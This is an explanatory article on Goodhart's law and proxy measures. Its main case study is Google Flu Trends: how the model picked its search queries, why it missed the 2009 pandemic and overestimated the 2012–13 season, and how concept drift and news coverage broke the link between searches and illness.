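# Goodhart's law and proxy measures in prediction systems: searches as a stand-in for illness

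## What is a proxy measure, and what does Goodhart's law say about it?

A proxy measure is a measurable signal that people use in place of a quantity they cannot observe quickly or cheaply. Employers use exam grades as a proxy for ability, and epidemiologists have used web searches about symptoms as a proxy for illness. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The better-known, shorter version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

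A proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to control anything, because the conditions that linked it to its target have changed. Influenza is a good case for studying both kinds of failure because health officials publish a weekly figure for the target, though somewhat late, and anyone can check the proxy against it.

### Counting flu, and guessing it sooner

In the United States, the official figure comes from ILINet, a network of health care providers that report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) puts the number of providers at nearly 3,000. Each week, they report how many patients they saw in total and how many had influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever above 100°F (about 38°C) with a cough or sore throat. The definition requires no laboratory test, so patients with other respiratory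 viruses can count too. The published ILI rate is the share of visits due to ILI, weighted by population. A rate of 4% means that about four in every hundred visits were for flu-like symptoms, not that 4% of the country was ill.

The surveillance week runs from Sunday to Saturday, and the CDC publishes that week's rate the following Friday, so a visit shows up in the data six to twelve days after it happens. The published rate is provisional because some providers report late. It takes at least two or three weeks after the week ends to settle, and the CDC occasionally revises it months later.

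A search engine, by contrast, counts queries as they arrive. Google Flu Trends, which Google ran from 2008 to 2015, used these counts to estimate the ILI rate without the six-day wait, so it was always at least a week ahead of ILINet. Such an estimate is called a nowcast because it gives the present value of a quantity before the official figure comes out, whereas a forecast estimates a future value.

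Searching and seeing a doctor are different acts, though. ILINet picks up only infections bad enough to send someone to a clinic, and Kandula and Shaman point out that it is not known how bad an infection has to be before someone searches for its symptoms. The ratio of searches to clinic visits can therefore change. People who build nowcasts estimate this ratio from past seasons and apply it to the current one, so the proxy is useful only while the old ratio holds.

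### How the link breaks

Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, half of those with flu look up their symptoms each week, and 50 healthy people search for the same words for other reasons. A week with 100 flu cases then produces 100 searchers, 50 of them ill and 50 healthy. Anyone who has learned this pattern from past data can estimate the number of flu cases by subtracting 50 from the number of searchers and doubling the result.

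| Week | People with flu | Ill searchers | Healthy searchers | All searchers | Estimated flu cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild flu | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Severe flu | 300 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 300 |
| Mild flu, alarming news | 100 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 300 |

The rule works in the severe week but fails in the week of alarming news, when a television report about flu prompts an extra 100 healthy people to search. The estimate is then three times the true figure.

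Statisticians describe such failures with probabilities, since in real data a given number of searches goes with a spread of flu rates and not with a single one. P(proxy) is the probability of each value of the proxy: how often, for instance, a week brings 200 searchers. P(target | proxy), read as "the probability of the target given the proxy", is the probability of each number of flu cases in weeks when the proxy has a given value. Multiplied together they describe the two quantities jointly:

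P(proxy, target) = P(target | proxy) × P(proxy)

Distribution shift is any change in this joint distribution between the data that went into fitting a model and the conditions in which people use it. Either factor can change. Suppose the town's past data came mostly from mild winters and a run of severe ones follows. Weeks with 200 searchers become common, so P(proxy) is different, but 200 searchers still mean 300 cases and the estimates stay right. (They stay right if the rule was correct at 200 to begin with. A modeller who had only ever seen between 60 and 120 searchers would be guessing at the shape of the relationship beyond that, and a severe winter could expose a bad guess.)

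The alarming news changes P(target | proxy), so 200 searchers now correspond to 100 cases. This kind of distribution shift, in which the same proxy value comes to correspond to a different target value, is called concept drift. It is harder to deal with for two reasons. First, more data from the old period cannot help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a relationship that no longer exists. Second, someone who watches only searches cannot tell the severe week from the news week until the doctors' figures come in, because both weeks have 200 searchers.

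Now suppose that the 100 extra searchers had never seen the news, and that a cough medicine company had paid them to search so that the published flu estimate would jump. The bottom row of the table would be the same, but for a different reason. The company has put pressure on the proxy, meaning that it acted in order to move it, whereas the news report increased searches only as a side effect. Interest in a news story fades, but the company has a reason to keep paying for as long as the estimate responds, and to pay more as more people come to rely on it.

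*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the effect of pressure on a measure mathematically. A statistician fits a linear formula to historical data that nobody has manipulated, then publishes the formula, as a lender might with a credit score. In the simplest version, the formula uses one characteristic of each applicant, with slope β. Applicants want a high predicted outcome, and inflating the characteristic by *a* raises the prediction by β*a*. It also has a cost of *ca*²/2, where a larger *c* means that faking is more costly. Applicants keep inflating the characteristic until the cost of a small further increase, *ca* per unit, equals the gain, β per unit, so *a* = β/*c*. Every prediction is then too high by β × β/*c*, or β²/*c*. With β = 2 and *c* = 4, each applicant inflates the characteristic by half a unit and each prediction is one unit too high.

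The error grows with the square of the slope, so the characteristics with the most weight in the formula cause the most error. The problem doesn't show up in the historical data, because nobody had a reason to fake anything when the statistician collected them. The true characteristic still predicts the outcome as well as ever, but the reported one now means something else, so pressure is one cause of concept drift. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who knows the cost of faking can cancel the error in this version by lowering the formula's intercept by β²/*c*. That condition is hard to meet, because people who fake their data seldom disclose the cost.

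### Fitting the past and predicting the future

Concept drift is the main reason to distinguish a model's fitted performance, which is its accuracy on the data its builders used to set it up, from its prospective performance, which is its accuracy on data that did not exist when they finalized it. Only prospective performance helps show whether a nowcast will be useful next winter.

A model's accuracy on its training data can overstate its accuracy on new data, even if the link between searches and illness never changes. A model that is flexible enough will fit the random quirks of its training data along with the real pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, because accuracy on the training data is a proxy for accuracy on new data, and training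 maximizes the proxy. The usual precaution is to test the model on data held back from training. This detects overfitting but not concept drift, because the held-back weeks come from the same years as the training data and share the same link between searches and illness.

The public archive of Google Flu Trends includes estimates that Google published live between September 2008 and August 2015, as well as estimates it produced by running later versions of the model on past seasons. A close match with recorded flu levels is much weaker evidence of predictive accuracy for the second group, because the engineers could see the flu data for those seasons before they settled on the model.

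Kandula and Shaman tested their forecasts by going back through past seasons week by week, fitting their models only to the data available at each point, and predicting the weeks that followed. They knew how every season had turned out when they chose their method, however, so the test is still a little easier than publishing predictions live.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for a more manageable quantity to guide their policy. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a particular definition of the money supply) that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. Britain changed its system of monetary management in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the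 1975 paper the law comes from, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short first-person account, that many of the old relationships had broken down by 1975. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock, the surge in inflation and the property boom and bust of 1973–74. Remarkably, though, the breakdown seemed most extreme for the monetary aggregates that central banks had picked as targets. "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us," Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, reportedly said.

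At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated the observation as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart has described this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

*On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, cites later evidence that gives Goodhart's law some support. In a 1985 study of several developed economies, an economist named Andersen found that in each country the targeted monetary aggregate related to the wider economy differently from the untargeted ones. This is the right comparison because an oil shock affects targeted and untargeted aggregates alike. It does not quite settle the matter, because central banks had chosen the aggregate with the steadiest record.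 The steadiest of several records is usually partly due to luck, so one would expect that aggregate to become a little less steady even if nobody had targeted it.

The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell reached a similar idea through evaluating social programmes. Some of his formulations date from 1969, before Goodhart's remark. The best-known version, in a 1970s paper reprinted as Campbell (2011), is a pair of "pessimistic laws". The more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in social decisions, the "more subject" it becomes to "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

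Campbell's claim about social processes goes further than Goodhart's sentence. He illustrates it with police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a force solves. Where superiors judged the police by this rate, burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed. This distorted both the statistic and the administration of justice. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors paid according to pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items that would be on the final test. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

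The sentence that people usually quote came two decades later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the spread of audit through British higher education: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, note that Strathern was following a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's example was the upper second, a good class of British degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another, even if nobody cheats.

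El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe Strathern's wording as probably the best-known form of the law. It differs from Goodhart's in ways that affect what counts as an example. In Strathern's sentence, "target" means a goal that people try to hit, whereas in the flu case it means the quantity one wants to know. Strathern's warning is therefore about a proxy that has become a goal. Goodhart was writing about the relationship between money and income, and about a central bank that acted on one to control the other. Goodhart also wrote "tend to", while Strathern's version allows no exceptions.

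Hood and Piotrowska point out that Goodhart's original formulation did not use the term "gaming", although the popular version calls to mind people who game a number. Goodhart later accepted that incentives were at the core of the law, in line with the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that people change their behaviour when policy changes. *Goodhart's law* adds that the authorities may also be at fault, because announcing a target gives them a motive to change their own conduct, or to overlook manipulation by others, so that they can claim success.

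*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) offers another reading, in which the law concerns regularities that are real, not spurious, but depend heavily on the institutions in place at the time of data collection. On this reading, a proxy that fails because its surroundings changed seems closely related to Goodhart's failed monetary targets, or even an example of the same thing. If the law is mainly about pressure applied for the sake of control, a proxy that drifts without that pressure has failed in some other way. Writers have applied the term to both kinds of failure, which is partly why Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divided it into four variants.

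## How did Google Flu Trends estimate flu from searches, and how badly did it fail?

Google's engineers tested 50 million search queries by computer, without deciding in advance which ones related to flu, and kept the 45 that together best matched the ILI rate in past winters. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, by Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, described the method in *Nature* in February 2009, three months after the service opened. Five of the six authors worked at Google and the sixth at the CDC.

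### From 50 million queries to 45

The engineers started with Google's search logs from 2003 to 2008. For each of the 50 million most common queries in the United States, they counted the searches in each state and week. A query meant an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" counted as two queries. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same state and week to get a query fraction, which doesn't rise merely because more people use Google.

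The engineers compared these fractions with the ILI rates that the CDC published for nine regions of the country. The CDC gave no figures outside the flu season, which left 128 usable weeks per region between September 2003 and March 2007, or 1,152 data points in total. They set aside another 42 weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, for a final test.

Each query then had to estimate the ILI rate by itself, through this formula:

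logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + ε

I is the share of visits due to ILI in a given region and week, Q is the query fraction, α is a number estimated from the data, and ε is the error. The logit, or log-odds, of a proportion p is ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, an ILI rate of 4% means odds of 4 to 96, and the logarithm of 4/96 is about −3.18. Using log-odds keeps the model's estimated rate between 0% and 100%. It also means that doubling the odds of a flu search multiplies the estimated odds of an ILI visit by 2^α, in quiet and busy weeks alike.

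To score a query, the engineers fitted the formula to 96 of a region's 128 weeks, used it to estimate the other 32, and calculated the correlation between those estimates and the CDC's figures. (A correlation, written r, is 1 when two series rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.) They did this four times in each of the nine regions, leaving out a different 32 weeks each time, which gave 36 correlations per query. The query's score was the average of the 36, after a standard transformation that gives more weight to differences between correlations close to 1. Using nine regions was a safeguard, since a query that matches flu by luck in one region is much less likely to match it in all nine. In total, the engineers fitted 450 million models.

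Finally, the engineers chose how many of the top queries to use. They added up the query fractions of the highest-ranked queries, including a few more each time, and checked each total against weeks not used to fit the model. The total of the top 45 did best. Accuracy dropped steeply after they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

All 45 queries were related to flu. Eleven concerned complications such as pneumonia, eight concerned cold and flu remedies, and others named symptoms or antibiotics. But 19 of the next 55 queries had nothing to do with flu, and they accounted for more than half of that group's search volume. One topic was high school basketball, whose season falls at about the same time as flu season.

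Finally, the engineers refitted the formula to all 1,152 points, using the combined fraction of the 45 queries, to get a single α for the whole country. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures across the nine regions. In the 42 weeks they had set aside, the average was 0.97, and every region's correlation was at least 0.92. During the 2007–08 season, they had also sent the CDC weekly estimates from preliminary versions of the model, one to two weeks ahead of the official reports.

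### Why the best of 50 million can mislead

Among 50 million series of random numbers unrelated to flu, the one that best matches the ILI rate will match it fairly well, simply because there are so many to choose from. Statisticians call this spurious correlation. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) describes how it gets worse as the number of candidate variables grows, and how a combination of several irrelevant variables can correlate very highly with a variable that is independent of them all. This second effect could arise in Google Flu Trends, which combined 45 search queries.

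A short calculation gives an idea of how good a chance match could be. The probability that one series of noise reaches a correlation of r with n independent observations is roughly (1 − r²)^((n−2)/2), which shrinks quickly as n grows. If there are N series to choose from, the best of them should reach about the value of r at which this probability is 1/N. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

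1 − r² ≈ N^(−2/(n−2))

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proves that when N is large the best chance correlation is very unlikely to go much above this value, and that it comes close to it if the series are independent and normally distributed. For N = 50 million, the result depends heavily on how many of the observations are really independent:

| Independent observations (n) | What this would mean | Best correlation by chance |
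|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | Every week in every region brings new information | 0.17 |
| 128 | Weeks are independent, but all nine regions move together | 0.50 |
| 20 | Each of four winters brings about five independent pieces of information | 0.93 |

The 1,152 flu observations are far from independent. The ILI rate rises and falls smoothly over a winter, so one week's rate is a good guide to the next, and neighbouring regions tend to have their epidemics at similar times. No chance match would come close to the model's correlation of 0.90 if the observations were independent, but if they contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, pure noise could have matched them as well as the finished model did.

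The formula is an approximation, but the exact probability is easy to calculate for 20 observations. One series of normally distributed noise has about a 1 in 15 million chance of a correlation of 0.9 or more, positive or negative, so about three in 50 million series should have a correlation that strong.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how many of Google's 45 queries were flukes. Nobody has established that the right number is 20, and real queries are not independent noise. The held-out season is also good evidence against pure luck, because a random series that matched flu by chance until March 2007 would have been unlikely to keep matching it for another year.

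But testing on the held-out season could not separate queries that follow flu from queries that follow winter, because flu came at the usual time in the winter of 2007–08. "High school basketball" would probably have done well in that test too. Telling the two apart requires an outbreak at an unusual time of year, and one began about five months after Google Flu Trends launched.

### The missed wave of 2009

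A new influenza virus, A/H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in the spring of 2009, when the flu season is normally ending. Visits for ILI jumped across much of the country in the week ending 2 May, but Google's estimates for May to August stayed at or below the level expected without an epidemic.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured how much of the wave the model had picked up. They subtracted the ILI rate expected without an epidemic from each week's rate and added up the excess over the whole wave. Nationally, the excess was 10.3 percentage points in the ILINet data and 0.3 in the Google estimates, about 3% as much. In New York City, which had its worst flu epidemic of the decade, ILI reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the highest Google estimate, for New York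 State, was 1.4%.

Three people at Google and one at the CDC wrote Google's own evaluation, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), which came out two years later. It found that the original model's correlation with ILINet fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in its first wave.

Olson and colleagues, however, report an R² of 0.91 for the same model in the same wave. R² is the square of the correlation, so this corresponds to an r of about 0.95, compared with Cook and colleagues' 0.29. The two results cover different weeks. Cook and colleagues counted from 29 March to 2 August but left out two weeks around the beginning of May because news coverage was so intense then. Olson and colleagues started on 26 April and included those two weeks. ILI jumped around that time, and if searches rose even slightly with it, those two points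 could account for much of the high correlation.

Even a high correlation would not have meant accurate estimates, because correlation does not depend on the level of the two series or the size of their changes. Suppose the true ILI rate in three successive weeks is 2%, 3% and 4%, and a model estimates 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the estimates rise only a tenth as much as the true rate. Something similar happened in New York City, where R² was 0.78 but the slope was 0.05, so the estimate rose by only 0.05 percentage points when the city's ILI rate rose by one point.

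The two groups disagree mainly about whether a high correlation shows that the model worked. Cook and colleagues concluded that the original model had performed well before and during the pandemic, partly because its correlation from March to December 2009 was 0.91. They explain that the autumn wave counted for more in that figure because it was much larger than the spring one. They also report that the typical size of the model's errors tripled during the pandemic, from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and that the estimates were too low by 1.4 points on average. Olson and colleagues argue that correlation is not enough to judge such a system, and that evaluators should also look at when an epidemic starts and peaks and how large it is. Their argument is more convincing, because a health department can't tell that a pandemic has arrived from estimates that follow the right pattern but stay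 within their normal range.

### A second model

Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. The engineers used much the same method, but added data from the first months of the pandemic and included rarer queries among the candidates. The new model had about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old one. Queries about complications of flu and their symptoms fell from 48% of the model's search volume to 17%, while queries about the symptoms of flu itself rose from 8% to 69%.

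Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 for the new model in the spring wave. This is a fitted result, because the engineers had used the spring figures to build the model. In the live test in the autumn, the model did quite well nationally, with an R² of 0.98, and captured 74% of the excess illness. In New York City, its estimates peaked three weeks too early.

The evaluation by Olson and colleagues covers ten flu seasons and separates the weeks used for fitting from the weeks that came afterwards. The table gives R² for each:

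| Area | Original model, fitting period | Original model, afterwards | Second model, fitting period | Second model, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

"Afterwards" means March 2007 to August 2009 for the original model, which includes both the successful held-out season and the pandemic. For the second model it means September 2009 to March 2013. Accuracy fell in every case except the second model in New York, which had fitted the city's past flu levels badly and tracked them better afterwards.

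### Too high for two years

The second model's estimates were reasonable in the mild season of 2010–11. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the estimates then exceeded the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. If the errors were due to chance, the estimates would have been too high about half the time.

Few people noticed the errors in the first of those two winters, because there was little flu and they were small in absolute terms. Lazer and colleagues point out that the errors were already large in proportion. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was about 65% above the CDC's figure.

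The model's error became obvious in the winter of 2012–13, during an early and moderately severe epidemic. ILINet's ILI rate peaked at 6.1% at the end of December. Google's estimate peaked three weeks later at 10.6%, which was 74% too high. Over the season, the model estimated 2.7 times as much excess illness as ILINet recorded. Google's estimates showed by far the worst flu season in over a decade, but in the official data it was about as severe as 2003–04.

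In the 2012–13 season, the national R² was 0.90 and the slope was 1.91, so the estimates rose nearly two points for every one-point rise in the official rate. R² had been about the same in spring 2009, when the model missed almost all of the epidemic.

An inaccurate estimate can still be useful if nothing better is available, so estimates are usually compared with those of a baseline, in this case a simple model that uses no search data. One baseline estimated the current ILI rate from the time of year and CDC figures that were already a few weeks old. Over a test period ending in September 2013, its estimates were off by an average of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google Flu Trends did.

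In *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014) compared Google Flu Trends with an even simpler method, which assumed that flu had not changed since the CDC's first figure for the previous week. They added up the squared errors for the 147 weeks from October 2010 to July 2013; squaring penalises large errors heavily. The total was 17.0 for repeating the previous week's figure and 177.4 for Google Flu Trends, equivalent to typical errors of about 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points. In the 29 weeks when flu was above its normal level, the previous week's figure came within 10% of the final figure 12 times, and the Google estimate did so twice.

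### Was the comparison fair?

Kandula and Shaman argue that critics had judged Google Flu Trends too harshly. Most earlier studies compared its estimates with the final ILI rates, which aren't available when officials have to make decisions. Officials have only the provisional rates, the first figures released, which also contain errors. On this view, a fair test compares how close the Google estimates and the provisional rates each came to the final rates.

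The first-release figure did. Kandula and Shaman calculated the mean squared error of both for the country and its ten health regions (the government had by then redrawn the original nine):

| Season | Google Flu Trends | First-release figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 0.274 | 0.191 | 1.4 |
| 2010–11 | 0.545 | 0.181 | 3.0 |
| 2011–12 | 0.353 | 0.158 | 2.2 |
| 2012–13 | 5.847 | 0.175 | 33 |
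| 2013–14 | 0.290 | 0.083 | 3.5 |
| 2014–15 | 0.338 | 0.119 | 2.8 |

The overall averages exclude 2012–13 because that season's errors were so large that they would dominate the result. In the remaining seasons, Google Flu Trends had a mean squared error of 0.364, about 2.5 times the first-release figure's 0.143. Squaring exaggerates the gap, and in percentage points the typical Google error was about 1.6 times as large. The ratio varied widely by region. The two were almost equally accurate in one region, while Google's squared error was 7.6 times as large in another.

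The reply makes the failure look smaller, but it was still a failure. The reply also depends on excluding 2012–13, the season in which the service did worst. That is reasonable for describing a normal winter, but not for deciding whether to rely on the service, because nobody knew beforehand that 2012–13 would be the exception.

This comparison is unfair to Google Flu Trends in one respect, because Google's estimate was ready six days before the first-release figure. At that point, the only official alternative was a forecast from earlier weeks' figures. In Kandula and Shaman's results, again leaving out 2012–13, one-week-ahead forecasts from official data alone had a mean squared error of 0.301, against 0.382 for Google Flu Trends over the same weeks. Google's error was lower than the forecasts' in 2014–15 (0.342 against 0.420) but far higher in 2012–13 (5.753 against 0.431).

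In most winters, the raw Google estimate was about as accurate as a competent forecast from old official data, or somewhat less accurate, and in one winter it was many times worse. That is a poor result from 50 million queries, but it doesn't show that the searches were useless. Kandula and Shaman found that estimates combining the searches with recent official figures were more accurate than the Google estimates alone.

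### The later versions and the end of the service

Google changed the American model three times after its launch:

| Version | In use from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | November 2008 | 45 queries, fitted to the winters of 2003–07 |
| Second | September 2009 | About 160 queries, fitted to data that included the first months of the pandemic |
| Third | August 2013 | Dampened sudden spikes in searches that coincided with news coverage, and used a different regression method |
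| Fourth | Autumn 2014 | Used the CDC's figures during the season as well as for fitting |

Google's engineers developed the third version in response to the overestimates of 2012–13, which they attributed to news coverage. They announced it in October 2013, nine months after the peak, and applied it to the weeks since the start of August. It used elastic net regression, which shrinks the predictors' weights and can drop weaker predictors, making overfitting less likely.

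The new estimates were better. Lazer and colleagues found them too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, or 74% of the time, compared with 93% before. Their average error was 0.211 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.233 of a model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year. With only about 30 weeks of data, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Martin and colleagues reported a more favourable result, with Google Flu Trends now beating the assumption that nothing had changed since the previous week, by a total squared error of 3.8 to 5.7. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimate for that winter's peak was about 30% too high, while Martin and colleagues found it 9% too high. The reason for this difference is unclear.

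Google never released the full list of queries for any version of the model, so outsiders could check the published estimates but not the model behind them. Lazer and colleagues found that a file on Google's site, labelled as the second model's estimates for earlier years, contained the original model's estimates. They could confirm this only because the Internet Archive had kept an old copy of the site. They tried to ask Google about it but could not find anyone to contact.

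When Google announced the fourth version in October 2014, it also described how the earlier ones had worked. The company retrained the model once a year, typically on the 50 to 300 queries that had given the best estimates for past seasons, then left it unchanged until the season ended. It is uncertain what this retraining involved, since Kandula and Shaman list no revision between 2009 and August 2013. Google acknowledged in the announcement that the model had "significantly overpredicted" flu in 2012–13. Before the fourth version, the model did not use official flu figures once a season was under way, so its estimates could be too high for 100 weeks with nothing in its design to correct them.

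The fourth version ran for a single season. Kandula and Shaman published the first assessment of it and found that its errors were similar to those of some earlier years and that it was not a great improvement on previous models.

On 20 August 2015 Google closed the public Flu Trends website. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) said the company would instead let institutions specialising in infectious disease use the data to build their own models. The first to receive the data were Columbia University's school of public health, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC's influenza division. Google told the trade publication MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect any lack of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*). Kandula and Shaman suspect that the service's reputation for overestimating flu contributed to the closure.

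## Why did searches stop tracking flu?

Some of the people who search for flu are ill and some are not. The share of a population that searches in a given week is therefore the sum of two parts:

search volume = (share ill × search rate of the ill) + (share well × search rate of the well)

Google could count the total number of flu-related searches, but not how many came from sick people and how many from healthy people. Its model relied on both groups searching at the same rates as in past winters, so any rise in total searches raised its estimate of illness.

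### How small a change is enough

In the town of 10,000 described earlier, about 50% of ill people and 0.5% of healthy people searched each week. The same invented rates show how Google's estimate could have peaked at 10.6% in the winter of 2012–13, when the official rate peaked at 6.1%. (The real figures are shares of visits to doctors, but it is simpler here to treat them as shares of the town.)

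| Week | Ill people | Ill searchers | Healthy searchers | All searchers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1% ill, usual search rates | 610 | 305 | 47 | 352 | 6.1% |
| 10.6% ill, usual search rates | 1,060 | 530 | 45 | 575 | 10.6% |
| 6.1% ill, more healthy people searching | 610 | 305 | 270 | 575 | 10.6% |

The last two rows have the same number of searchers, so a model calibrated on the usual rates gives the same estimate for both. The estimate is too high for the last row, where the search rate of healthy people has risen from 0.5% to about 2.9%. That rise is enough to cause the error because healthy people make up 94% of the town. For ill people to cause the same error, their search rate would have to rise from 50% to 87%.

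Fewer searches by healthy people cannot alone explain large underestimates. Even if healthy people stopped searching, the estimate in this town would fall by only about one percentage point, whereas the original model's estimates during the 2009 pandemic were too low by 1.4 points on average. Given these rates, ill people must also have been making fewer of the searches the model used.

It is hard to measure how often sick and healthy people search for flu, because this requires both a person's search history and a record of their health. *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* (Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues, 2021) used both for 644 Americans who let a survey company track their browsing. People in households where someone had a fever and cough at some point in the winter of 2014–15 made 1.57 times as many flu-related searches as the others (95% confidence interval 1.05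 to 2.34).

This ratio covers a whole winter, but a household is ill for only a small part of it. If the illness lasted one week in 20, a ratio of 1.57 would mean that people searched about 12 times as often in that week as in a healthy one. The confidence interval allows anything from 2 to 28 times, whereas the invented rates were based on a factor of 100. With a smaller gap, a change in healthy people's searches distorts the estimate more easily. If the ill searched only 12 times as often as the well, a rise in healthy people's search rate from 0.5% to just under 0.8% would be enough to produce the 2012–13 error.

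### Season mistaken for flu

David Lazer described Google Flu Trends as "part flu detector, and part winter detector" in Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*. Searches that track winter rather than flu make the estimate too low when flu arrives in spring, as it did in 2009.

The high school basketball queries that critics cite to support this charge were never in the model, so they can't have caused the failure. Critics believed Google's engineers had removed them by hand, but they ranked below the automatic cut-off that Ginsberg and colleagues describe. They do show that the method could give high scores to queries that had nothing to do with flu.

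The model could also have picked up the seasonal pattern of winter illness through medical queries. According to Cook and colleagues, about 88% of the original model's search volume concerned complications and their symptoms, cold and flu remedies, antibiotics, and related diseases such as strep throat. People look these things up for many winter infections.

However, there is good evidence that the model tracked more than the time of year. In the second wave of the pandemic, its estimates were far too low, but they peaked in the same week of October as the ILINet figures. Flu had peaked between late December and early March in the six previous seasons, so a model that followed only the calendar would not have peaked in October.

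The seasonal explanation therefore accounts for at most part of the 2009 failure. It does not explain the winter of 2012–13, when a different model overestimated flu during an ordinary season.

### Different words for the same illness

Cook and colleagues came closest to testing an explanation of the 2009 failure. They built separate flu estimates from three queries in the original model: "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia". Before the pandemic, all three estimates tracked the ILI rate closely. During the pandemic, the estimate from "symptoms of flu" still did, but the other two were well below it, especially in the autumn.

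This mattered because queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 42% of the original model's search volume, but only 6% of the second model's. The shortfall also extended beyond complications. When Cook and colleagues built an estimate from each category of query in the original model, all but one were too low.

The test shows which searches fell short but not why. People with the new virus may have had the usual symptoms but typed "flu" because the word was everywhere. Or they may have had fewer of the complications that the model relied on, so their searches accurately described a different illness. Cook and colleagues mention the complications of the new virus and changes in how people sought health information as possible causes. They add that people may use different words for flu in summer than in winter, so the season could have affected the wording of searches.

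The pandemic affected unusually many young people, which Olson and colleagues list among the possible reasons for the model's poor performance. When a child is ill, a parent does the searching, and the survey by Wojcik and colleagues suggests that mothers and fathers search differently. Fathers made almost nine times as many flu-related searches when their children had symptoms, although the confidence interval is very wide (2 to 42 times). Mothers searched a lot whether or not their children were ill. A change in who catches flu could therefore change the number of searches per case, even if parents' habits stayed the same.

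Replacing the queries fixed the estimates for 2009 but may have made the model more sensitive to news coverage. The share of queries containing the word "flu" rose from 14% in the original model to 72% in the second, and their share of the search volume rose from 2% to 38%. Someone who reads an alarming article about flu is much more likely to search for "flu" than for "bronchitis". Google's engineers later asked whether the 2009 update had caused "unforeseen side effects", but did not answer directly.

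### News coverage

In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google explained why the company had overestimated flu in 2012–13. They concluded that heavy news coverage had led worried people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned four years earlier that "panic and concern among healthy individuals" could exaggerate the estimates.

Google had seen this happen on a small scale on the day the service opened. A *New York Times* article about the launch mentioned one of the queries in the model, and searches for it rose immediately, with no flu outbreak to explain the rise. The engineers therefore kept the query list secret and used software to detect sudden spikes and remove them from the data. They designed the software around their finding that most spikes caused by news lasted three to seven days. It did not catch the increase in searches in the winter of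 2012–13, which lasted the whole season.

The model's design increased the effect of such surges on its estimates. It added up the query counts without giving each query its own weight, so the most popular queries had the most influence. If one query supplies a fifth of the total and news coverage triples it, the total rises by 40% even if every other query stays the same.

Other studies support the idea that news prompts flu searches. *Incidence of Online Health Information Search* found that both flu incidence and media attention predicted searches for flu symptoms. Adding incidence to the statistical model increased the explained variation by about 2%, and adding media attention increased it by about another 7%. Covid-19 coverage later had a similar effect on American flu searches, according to *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*.

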